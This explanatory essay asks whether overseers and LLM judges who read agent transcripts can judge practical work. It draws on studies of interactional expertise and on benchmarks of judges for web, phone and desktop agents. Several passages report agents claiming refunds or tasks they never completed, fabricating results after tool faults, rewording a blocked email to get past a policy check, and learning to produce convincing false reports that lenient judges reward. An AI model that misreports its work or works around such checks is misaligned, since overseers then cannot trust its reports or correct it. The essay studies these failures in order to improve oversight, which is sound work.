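# Can Overseers Who Only Read Transcripts Judge Practical Agentic Work?

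## What does an overseer who reads a transcript have to go on?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, query databases or issue payments as well as write text. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and plan laboratory experiments. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each piece of work is acceptable. Often the overseer has only a transcript, the written record of the run (also called a "trajectory" or "trace"). It contains the instructions, the messages, the agent's tool calls, the tools' output and the agent's closing report. The overseer mostly wants to know the environment state, which is the actual condition of the files, database, website or laboratory sample after the agent has acted. Reading the transcript is enough if it shows that state accurately and clearly, but some transcripts are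 misleading, and in others the important detail is easy to miss among thousands of lines.

### One refund

In an invented run, a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has a refund policy in its instructions and a few tools. It looks up the order, finds the price, and calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the customer's card. The tool returns "accepted". The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded $60.

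A transcript normally records the agent's tool calls, the tools' replies, and the agent's self-report, which is what it told the customer. It doesn't include the shop's database, where a $60 refund against that order either exists or doesn't. If the agent queries the refund record before closing, the transcript also shows what the record contained, but only at that moment.

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction. It defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. If an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success, a run in which the agent reports completion but the environment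 state shows failure.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a setup that separates the agent's self-report, the transcript and the outcome. The agent can reach the database only through its tools, and a second language model plays the customer, who cannot see the tool calls. The customer therefore has only the agent's self-report, while a transcript reader also has the tool calls and the tools' replies. The scoring program compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave.

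### What can be missing or wrong

Even the parts that belong in a transcript, such as the instructions, can be incomplete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because the test, the software around the model and the model's provider each contribute part of the input. If the log leaves out the refund policy, for example, a reader can't tell whether the kettle qualified for a refund.

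Calls can also be missing from the log, or recorded without the details a reader needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In another of its scenarios, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent retries with different wording, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the customer lookup and the final email, a reader cannot tell whether the agent got around the check or was never blocked.

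A single line in a transcript can also represent a lot of activity. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the transcript shows one call to a script, apparently for refreshing a cache, and an exit code of 0, the usual sign of success. The script is malicious, but only the operating system's logs show what it did. Work that an agent schedules for later may be recorded in a different file. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, reports that a timed job can run in a separate session with its own record. Some logs deliberately omit the model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, excludes it partly because model providers' contracts may prohibit logging it.

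The tools' replies look like harder evidence, but a reply is only a message about the state. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as an action, a reply *r*, the state before, *S*, and the state after, *S′*. They call a tool atomic when *r* faithfully reports the change from *S* to *S′*, and they list the ways in which real tools fall short:

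- The connection times out after the server has already started, or even finished, the job.
- A successful write stays invisible for a while, so an immediate check finds the old value.
- A compound operation completes only in part and still returns a success code.
- Another process changes the record between the agent's reading and its writing.

The kettle refund could go wrong in any of these ways. For example, if the payment goes through but the agent never receives the reply, an agent that retries without checking pays the customer twice, and the transcript shows one error followed by one success.

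In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) found a less noticeable failure in a live data service. They sent it four variants of a query with filters for job seniority and number of employees. In the vendor's own notation, the query returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of the vendor's "vp" returned none. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as a query with no size filter. All four replies had the web's standard success code and no error message.

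Earlier errors then carry over into the agent's closing report. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. The agent fabricated results when it first received faulty data and accepted it without noticing the problem.

### Why anyone relies on transcripts

An overseer could verify a refund by checking the database every time. That works in τ-bench because Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes permit only one final database state. Much practical work has no single correct end state. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that operate websites, points out that experts need time to write checking rules for every task, and that the rules can reject valid solutions nobody foresaw, such as a different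 but equally suitable listing. Expert review avoids that problem but is slow and expensive.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give the verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *ŷ = J(x, C)*, where *x* is the thing to judge, *C* is the supplied context (such as a grading guide or a reference answer) and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge's only evidence is *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. The attraction is speed, and Advani puts a judge call at about four seconds.

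Speed matters a great deal in training, where developers use judges' verdicts to choose which runs a model should imitate and as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* that a judge that takes the agent's claims at face value may reward convincing false reports, and that the agent can learn to produce them.

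Reading the transcript can also show an overseer what the refund record may leave out, such as whether the agent asked the customer to confirm before it paid. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can break the policy by skipping this step and still leave exactly the right database.

### Scoring the overseer

Researchers measure how good an overseer is by comparing its verdicts with a reference outcome, such as hidden software tests, a database check, an expert's label or a laboratory measurement. The reference can be faulty too, as the unconfirmed refund shows, but the following definitions assume it is right. The false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs that the overseer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good runs that it rejects. The catch rate is the share of failed runs that the overseer rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate.

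Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 800 of them right. A judge accepts 760 of the 800 successes and 120 of the 200 failures. Its verdict matches the reference in 840 cases, made up of 760 correct acceptances and 80 correct rejections. Although this is 84% agreement, the judge has caught only 80 of the 200 failures, and 120 of the 880 runs it accepts have failed. A judge that accepted every run without reading it would agree with the reference 80% of the time.

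| Measure | The judge | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 84% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | 60% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 0% |
| Failures among accepted runs | 13.6% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 |
| Youden's index | 0.35 | 0 |

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match, and it makes a lenient judge look better than it is when most runs succeed. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches expected by chance. The reference passes 80% of the runs and the judge passes 88%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those pass rates would match in 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 72.8% of cases. Kappa takes the amount by which the judge's actual agreement, 84%, exceeds that figure and divides it by the largest possible excess: (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a case where 90% agreement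 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.44. If two graders both pass every run, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Youden's index is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, here 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Zero means the judge does no better than guessing, and 1 means it makes no errors. The index depends only on the two error rates, so if they stay the same, changing the mix of good and bad runs doesn't affect it. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer it to kappa for choosing judges because, they argue, kappa measures consistency between raters, which is irrelevant once the truth is known. They also show that a difference in true success rates appears in the judge's acceptance rates multiplied by the index. If a better agent raises the shop's true success rate from 80% to 90%, this judge's acceptance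 rate rises only from 88% to 91.5%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits judges that give a score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a rule. The first was right 90% of the time, caught 57% of the violations and raised false alarms on 8% of the acceptable responses. The second was right 85% of the time, caught 76% of the violations and raised false alarms on 15%. The first judge is better by accuracy, but the second is better by Youden's index, 0.61 to 0.49. The index weighs the two error rates equally, so a developer for whom a missed violation matters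 far more, or far less, than an unnecessary review would want different weights.

A judge's raw acceptance rate is a poor estimate of success for the same reason. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge with a 30% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate. This judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 75% and understates it above that. The refund judge overstates it for any agent whose true rate is below about 92%. Such leniency is plausible. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 faulty high-school programs. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

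### Missed faults and unrecorded faults

The refund judge may have accepted the 120 failures for different reasons. In some cases, the agent may have looked up the kettle and told the customer that the money was on its way without ever calling the refund tool. This is a missed fault, because the reader could have found it by comparing the message with the list of calls. In other cases, the agent may have called the tool and received "accepted", but the payment system then dropped the refund. This is an unrecorded fault. The transcript matches a successful one line for line, so even a careful reader can't find the fault.

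*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record with too little information and a weak method of judging produce the same error rate. A developer therefore cannot tell from the error rate alone which problem the judge has.

Overseers must read transcripts better to catch the faults they miss, and long runs make that hard. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, note that the evidence for one consequential choice can be spread over messages, tool results and intermediate files. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset changes which population the analysis describes. Adding more information to the prompt may not help. When Advani gave judges the full task specification, the best judge's score barely changed, and Advani concluded that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it".

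Unrecorded faults limit how many failures any reader can catch. Suppose 50 of the shop's 200 failures have transcripts that look exactly like those of successful runs. A reader who never rejects a good run can then catch at most 150 failures, or 75%. To catch more, the reader would have to reject some successful refunds whose transcripts look the same. Besides "comply" and "violate", Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict for such cases, undecidable from the record. They prove that if the log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide compliance with that rule from the log, however many events it contains. Adding the field, such as an approval stamp, would make it possible for a reader to find some of these faults. For a payment that failed after the transcript ended, You and colleagues' remedy is to make a fresh observation before giving the verdict, by querying the state,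 rereading the files or rerunning the critical step.

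## Does being able to talk about a practical field qualify someone to judge work in it?

Even with a complete and accurate transcript, an overseer must be able to tell which lines matter. Many overseers have never done the work they judge. A manager may approve software without being able to write it, and a grants committee may fund experiments that none of its members could run. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, argue that people can learn to make sound technical judgements by talking with practitioners for long enough, without learning to do the work. Their experiments show that an outsider can learn to talk like a practitioner, but provide much less evidence about whether that outsider can tell a well-executed procedure from a botched one.

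### Talking and doing

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language without that ability. The term "interactional expertise" came out of Collins's fieldwork among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could discuss the physics with them fairly well over coffee and lunch, although he couldn't do a calculation or help build the apparatus.

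This kind of fluency takes years. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, say that it comes from immersion in practitioners' conversation and that textbooks can't replace it, because the conversation carries tacit knowledge, which practitioners show in doing or speaking but do not or cannot fully write down. For example, the physicist Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility by 1996, when he published a paper linking his old signals to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Specialists knew to ignore the paper, but an outsider could not have learned that from reading it, because it looked respectable.

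Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis holds that, in principle, no test involving language alone could distinguish a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner. They also claim that the outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. This second claim matters more for an overseer, but it doesn't follow from the first.

Their argument starts from the division of labour in science. Specialists don't do each other's jobs, so reviewers often have to assess work they couldn't have carried out. Reviewers and applicants do share a language, however. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, therefore describe interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees. Collins and Evans add that reviewers could not assess papers or grant applications without it,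 and that managers of technical projects and coaches who never played the sport rely on it too.

### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, the Cardiff group adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, using people in place of the machine. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, describe a game with three players:

1. The judge belongs to the group whose expertise is at stake. Of the two hidden players, the non-pretender belongs to the same group and the pretender doesn't.
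2. The judge sends both of them questions. The non-pretender answers naturally, and the pretender answers as a member of the group would.
3. The judge compares the answers and decides which player is the pretender.

If pretenders have spent years talking with the group, judges should do little better than guess. Colour-blind people are a good test case because they hear others talk about colour all their lives, while people with ordinary colour vision rarely hear colour-blind people describe their experience. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note without a reference, similarly live among people who mostly lack it. Collins, Evans and colleagues ran the game in both directions for both groups. Judges could tell pretenders from real members only when the pretenders lacked long exposure to the other group's talk.

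In *American Scientist* (2008), a reviewer of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* objected that seeing colour is a normal capacity, not an expertise. The result still shows that people can talk convincingly about an experience they lack. Later work by other researchers is consistent with this. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports a study of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, which found that the blind participants had a rich understanding of colour from language alone.

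In the gravitational-wave game, one gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two mistook the physicist for Collins.

The rules helped him. Collins and Evans list them as no mathematical questions, no personal questions, and editing to remove obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, another review of the book, calls the ban on mathematics a serious gap and quotes an experimental gravitational-wave physicist who said mathematics was central to his work. Passing showed that Collins's prose answers were indistinguishable from a physicist's, but the game did not require him to assess anyone else's work.

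### Can a fluent outsider mark the answers?

In 2015 Collins took part in a second game that did test this. Nine people each answered eight new questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers scored the 72 shuffled answers from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person could earn up to 32 points.

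| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the research | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The last column is the best evidence here that a fluent outsider can judge. Collins had never built a detector, but he graded answers about detectors roughly as the specialist markers did. He put the specialists 10 points above the astronomers, and the specialist markers put them 8 points above.

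Collins also made a mistake on a question about why a detector might go underground. He marked the physicists down because he thought that the main disturbance came from changes in air density caused by wind. That had been the accepted view when he was deeply involved in the field, but the physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He had missed the change and felt sure that he was right.

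Physics World argues that a professional physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than someone with interactional expertise, because experience with instruments, data and mathematics carries over. Collins later asked two such physicists to mark the answers. One gave the four groups 19, 18, 19 and 17, which is close to random. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins calls the second result puzzling and suspects that style played a part. Two markers are too few to settle the argument, but if the aim was to find the people who could do the physics, the second marker did better than the specialists, who put Collins within two points of their colleagues.

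The two social scientists without a background in the subject barely separated anyone. Collins concludes that to the public "all 'experts' look the same".

He has since applied the same worry to language models. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that people take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. In their view, models lack the experience of a scientific community that tells its members what not to read. They asked several models to write up an invented detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO couldn't detect a system with so heavy a component. Only one or two models flagged the neutron star's impossible mass, and none flagged that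 LIGO couldn't have detected the merger.

Stronger models may well catch both errors, but the team's other demonstration depends less on a model's ability. The team gave a custom version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two experts gave ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10 on five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but not derive from theory. The altered version answered, for example, that the constant can be derived from ways of packing spheres, and both experts gave that answer 0. Its answers were still fluent and detailed, and the team saw no reason why non-specialists would doubt them.

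### What the critics dispute

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, think the imitation game, which tests who sounds like an insider, sets the wrong standard. It would exclude an outsider who might contribute something useful to a field by seeing it differently. Plaisance and Kennedy prefer an early definition by Collins and Evans, which required only "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse the field sociologically.

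Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, and that most of their experiments compare groups and don't support conclusions about individuals. They also fear that a looser definition would admit anyone with strong views and a stake in the matter, such as parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. The parents' vivid experience did not equip them to assess the evidence on vaccine safety. American Scientist points out that a juror or a patient can't learn from the theory how much interactional expertise is enough for a given decision, and neither side resolves this difficulty.

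Goddiksen (2014) argues that people can gain interactional expertise partly through ordinary education, so a teaching assistant might have it. Collins and Evans reply that classrooms teach the language of "science-as-taught-in-classrooms", which differs from the language research scientists speak. Goddiksen also disputes their claim that the researchers' language needs practitioners to keep it alive. Collins's mistake about underground detectors suggests that an individual, at least, needs regular contact with practitioners to keep their command of it.

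Ribeiro and Lima (2016) object that deep understanding depends on practice. They distinguish learning through talk alone, learning through talk while physically near the work, and learning by doing the work, and they argue that the type of immersion determines how much a person understands. Part of their evidence is that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans respond that a visit may speed up learning without being necessary for it. The trainees' reports can't show whether more conversation would have helped as much.

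Ribeiro and Lima also argue that the game measures the judge's skill more than the pretender's. For instance, colour-blind judges know that colour-seeing people wrongly think colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can catch a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Collins and Evans say that knowing what colour-seeing people believe is itself interactional expertise, which the judges picked up in conversation, but they accept that all three players affect the outcome. A pass is therefore weaker evidence about any one person, since the pretender may have been good or the judge may have asked poor questions.

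### Judges who can only read

In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues removed the judge's questions, which makes their version closer to reading a transcript. Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined crossing the road at a junction with traffic lights and described their thoughts aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers transcribed the 32 descriptions. Each of 221 judges then read or listened to them one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

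The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists and 136 other sighted people, who had little contact with blind people. The specialists held master's degrees in teaching blind people to get around and had 13 years of experience on average. The table shows *d′*, which measures how well judges separated genuine accounts from imitations. A *d′* of zero means they did no better than guessing. If half the accounts were genuine, a judge who favoured neither answer would be right about 68% of the time with a *d′* of 0.94, and about 59% with a *d′* of 0.44.

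| Judges | Genuine blind accounts or sighted pretenders | Genuine sighted accounts or blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were the best at spotting sighted pretenders. The specialists scored between the other two groups, but their advantage over the other sighted judges was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). Years of professional contact may still have helped them a little. Some judges may have used length as a clue, though, because the genuine blind accounts averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184.

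The other column went against the theory, because sighted judges could distinguish blind people posing as sighted from people who really were sighted. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, and had imitated them well in Collins and Evans's earlier games. Arsal and colleagues suggest that someone who has never seen may be unable to describe what seeing is like, as philosophers who tie understanding to the body would expect. Across all groups, judges were also more likely to call an account genuine than an imitation.

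The judges had to decide who was speaking and were not asked whether the crossing described was safe, so even a perfect score would not show an ability to judge practical work. A mobility specialist might be poor at identifying the speaker but excellent at judging whether the crossing was safe.

### What written instructions leave out

In the early 1970s, long before the imitation game, Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. In *Changing Order* (1985) he added that contact with a go-between who had not built a laser was never enough.

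One difficulty was that an electrical lead had to be short. The first successful builders didn't realise this mattered. Their layout happened to keep the lead short, so they had no reason to mention it in their papers. Commoncog, a website on business expertise, explains Collins's distinction between knowledge like this, which people could in principle spell out, and the bodily knowledge involved in riding a bicycle, which a person can only get through physical practice.

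The laser teams could tell without an expert whether they had succeeded, because they could see whether their laser worked. Someone reading a record of the construction without that check would have had trouble judging the work. The design could look right while the record left out the one measurement that explained the failure.

Medical educators have a similar concern about examinations. In 1990 the American educator George Miller arranged the assessment of doctors as a four-level pyramid. At the bottom level a doctor *knows* the facts, which a multiple-choice paper can test. At the second the doctor *knows how* to apply them, which can be tested with, for instance, a written case. At the third the doctor *shows how* while an assessor watches, by examining an actor who plays a patient. The top level is what the doctor *does* in everyday practice. The imitation game tests up to the second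 level, because a player can pass by explaining how to do something.

Success at the lower levels does help predict performance at the top. Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) followed 208 Ontario doctors whose practices came up for random inspection 7 to 10 years after they had taken Canada's national examinations. Doctors with written scores in the lowest quarter had more than three times the odds of an unacceptable rating. Only 15 doctors received such a rating, so the estimate is rough. The inspectors themselves judged care through records and conversation, using patient charts and an interview.

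Rethans and colleagues (1991) sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 36 Dutch general practitioners, and later tested the same doctors on the same complaints under examination conditions. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. In a normal working day, doctors often didn't do things they had shown they could do.

Miller's pyramid ranks evidence about the person doing the work, and someone judging that work may not need to reach its top level. A retired surgeon whose hands now shake can still recognise a good operation. But that surgeon learned to do so in the operating theatre, and it is still unclear how much of this skill someone could learn from conversation alone.

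### Judging an argument and judging a performance

Collins's 2000 argument with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, shows what a person can learn through conversation. LIGO was about to run detectors with arms 4 kilometres long, and one of its scientists thought the team did not yet understand the sources of noise well enough. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity.

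Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the instrument and which the full-sized detectors would need. Barish said no. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could add noise. Barish agreed that it could, but only "technical noise", which he thought would take hard work to deal with but was not a fundamental obstacle.

This was good reviewing. Using only his command of the language, Collins noticed that the prototype had been tested under different conditions from those that mattered. But Collins and Evans quote his own verdict that interactional expertise is "not a sufficient basis" for deciding how much noise the detector would have. His reason was that Barish had to act on the decision and take responsibility for it. A simpler reason is that the two men disagreed about how a machine would behave, and someone had to run it to find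 out.

A transcript reader with the same fluency could ask the same sort of question, such as whether a software test ran with the settings that customers use. The reader would have more trouble judging from text whether someone carried out a physical step well. A surgeon rating a video of an operation can at least see the operating surgeon's hands, while someone reading a novice's laboratory notes has only what the novice thought worth writing down.

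## How often do LLM judges agree with what an agent really did?

Researchers have scored LLM judges on thousands of runs by agents that operate websites, phones, desktops and office software. The best judges match the reference outcome about nine times in ten, but the same model can do much worse with a different method or a harder question. In most of these studies, the reference outcome is the opinion of people who read the same record, and their opinion may differ from what the agent really did.

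### Websites

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs in which four agents shopped, posted on forums, searched the web and updated business records. Experts labelled the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. Two experts labelling the same runs agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Most of the 12 LLM judges also saw the agent's actions and reasoning, but they saw only the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page.

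No judge reached a precision of 70%, which means that more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and rejected 17% of the successful runs. In the three largest sets of tasks, experts passed slightly more than a quarter of the runs. At that success rate, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 13% of the failed runs. Because failures were so common, these made up almost a third of the runs it accepted.

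The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite mistake, rejecting 44% of the runs that the experts accepted. In one task, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly answers "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, but the check fails the run because it accepts only those three words. Such errors changed the ranking of agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by 42% to 33%.

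Some of the judges' errors came from overlooking the request. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent found the driving time the user wanted but reported that the task was impossible. The judge accepted the run because the time had been on the screen. Judges were much worse at spotting unwanted side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

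### Phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, and tested them on 931 runs across 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. The students passed 492 runs and failed 439, so a judge that accepted every run would be right 53% of the time.

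The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The error rates in this table follow from the recall and balanced accuracy the study reports for each judge.

| What the judge saw | Model | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| All screenshots, with taps marked | GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 15% | 4% |
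| All screenshots, with taps marked | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| Final screenshot and its text outline | GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 7% | 38% |

The second and third judges used the same method on the same runs, but switching the model raised the false acceptance rate from 15% to 40%. The fourth judge saw only how each run ended and rejected many runs that had succeeded earlier. The effect of screenshots is clearer in the researchers' own simple method, whose accuracy with GPT-5-mini rose from 83.8% with the final screenshot to 90.8% with up to 48. The verdicts also varied a little by chance. When the researchers ran this method three times on the same 100 runs, GPT-5-mini's verdict changed on six of them.

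Errors on single runs matter less when comparing agents, because many of them average out. The most accurate judge ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark almost exactly as the annotators did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Errors matter more when a judge's verdicts are used to train an agent. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, taking the reward either from a program that inspects the phone's state or from one of three judges. At its best, the agent trained with the program completed 54.6% of the easy tasks, compared with 45.4% for the agent trained with the most accurate judge and 39.9% for the one trained with the worst. The agent trained with the program had an advantage, however, because the same program scored the final test.

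### Changes that never appear on screen

To find runs that are hard for almost any method, the researchers picked out those that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good runs rejected** | | | |
| Relying on the last screen | The agent creates a folder, then moves to another screen | 12 | 1 |
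| Unfamiliar form of success | The task is to start a chat, but the judge expects a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible change | The agent adds songs to a queue but never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
| Missing confirmation | No screen shows that a profile has become private | 2 | 1 |
| **Failed runs accepted** | | | |
| Ignored condition | The agent picks a car park that may not be the nearest | 5 | 27 |
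| Partial completion | The agent types a note but never saves it | 5 | 27 |
| Misleading resemblance | The screen looks like the right one but isn't | 8 | 17 |

GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict and Qwen was mostly too lenient, so a developer needs to know which model is judging to correct for its bias.

The song queue task shows a problem that better reading can't fully solve. The agent chose "Add to queue" from a menu for each song, but no screenshot shows what the queue contained afterwards. The judges rejected the run for lack of proof. The annotators had the same screenshots but accepted it, so they must have inferred from the agent's actions that the songs were there. They were probably right, but if the app had dropped a song, they couldn't have known from the record.

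The unsaved note is the reverse case. The work looks finished because the file name and text are on the screen, but the file doesn't exist.

### Tool calls without results

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives judges even less evidence. In each of 3,808 workflows, the judge sees the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the agent's proposed calls, but no tool outputs. The reference is a program that compares the calls with a known correct sequence and gives four scores between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, the structure of the parameters, the order of the calls and how much of the request the calls cover. The judge scores the same four things, but can only answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

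If the program gives a score of *p* and the judge gives *ℓ*, their match is 1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|. Alignment is the average match as a percentage. An alignment of 80% means that the two scores differ by 0.2 on average, not that 80% of the verdicts are right. A judge can't reach 100% if the program gives scores such as 0.75, because the judge can't give those scores.

The hard version of each task has the same correct calls as the easy one but a vaguer request. According to the study's summary, all six judges had an alignment of 77 to 82% on the hard versions when they didn't have the correct sequence to compare against. The full results range from 69 to 85%, depending on which model proposed the calls. For each of those models, the best and worst judges were within about four points of each other. Combining all six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge, which suggests that they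 make the same mistakes.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task sets this ceiling. That seems right for the stronger agents, but the prompt and the program lower it too. The prompt told judges to start from full marks. Starting from half marks instead raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, and by at most one point for the others. The program penalised harmless extras that a human annotator accepted, so it agreed with the annotator on parameters only 82.5% of the time.

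Showing a judge the correct calls didn't always help. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points on average, and the researchers think this is because the model marked down valid sequences that came in a different order. On hard requests, the model scored 78.9% whether it was given the correct calls for that task or for a different one, so it was evidently not using the correct answer to judge better.

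### Why the figures differ

The studies report different measures (precision, accuracy and alignment), so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. Even within one study, the result depends on what the judge has to decide.

*OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The judge answered the same questions from the run's screenshots. The paper measures the judge's agreement with the annotators by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common answer.

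| Question | Best judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

A completed subgoal often leaves something visible, such as a new file in a folder. Whether a subgoal is feasible is harder to see, because a menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. People called a subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 9.7% without extra reasoning and 5.1% with it.

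Agreement also depends on the form of the evidence. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask whether a web agent saw the information its answer depends on. One agent, for example, recommended a beginner's course on Coursera without opening the course's page. The judge works only from screenshots captured during the run. When it first writes down the evidence visible in each screenshot and judges from these notes, it agrees with human labels on 89 to 97% of runs, depending on their length. When it judges directly from the images, it agrees on only 58 to 72%.

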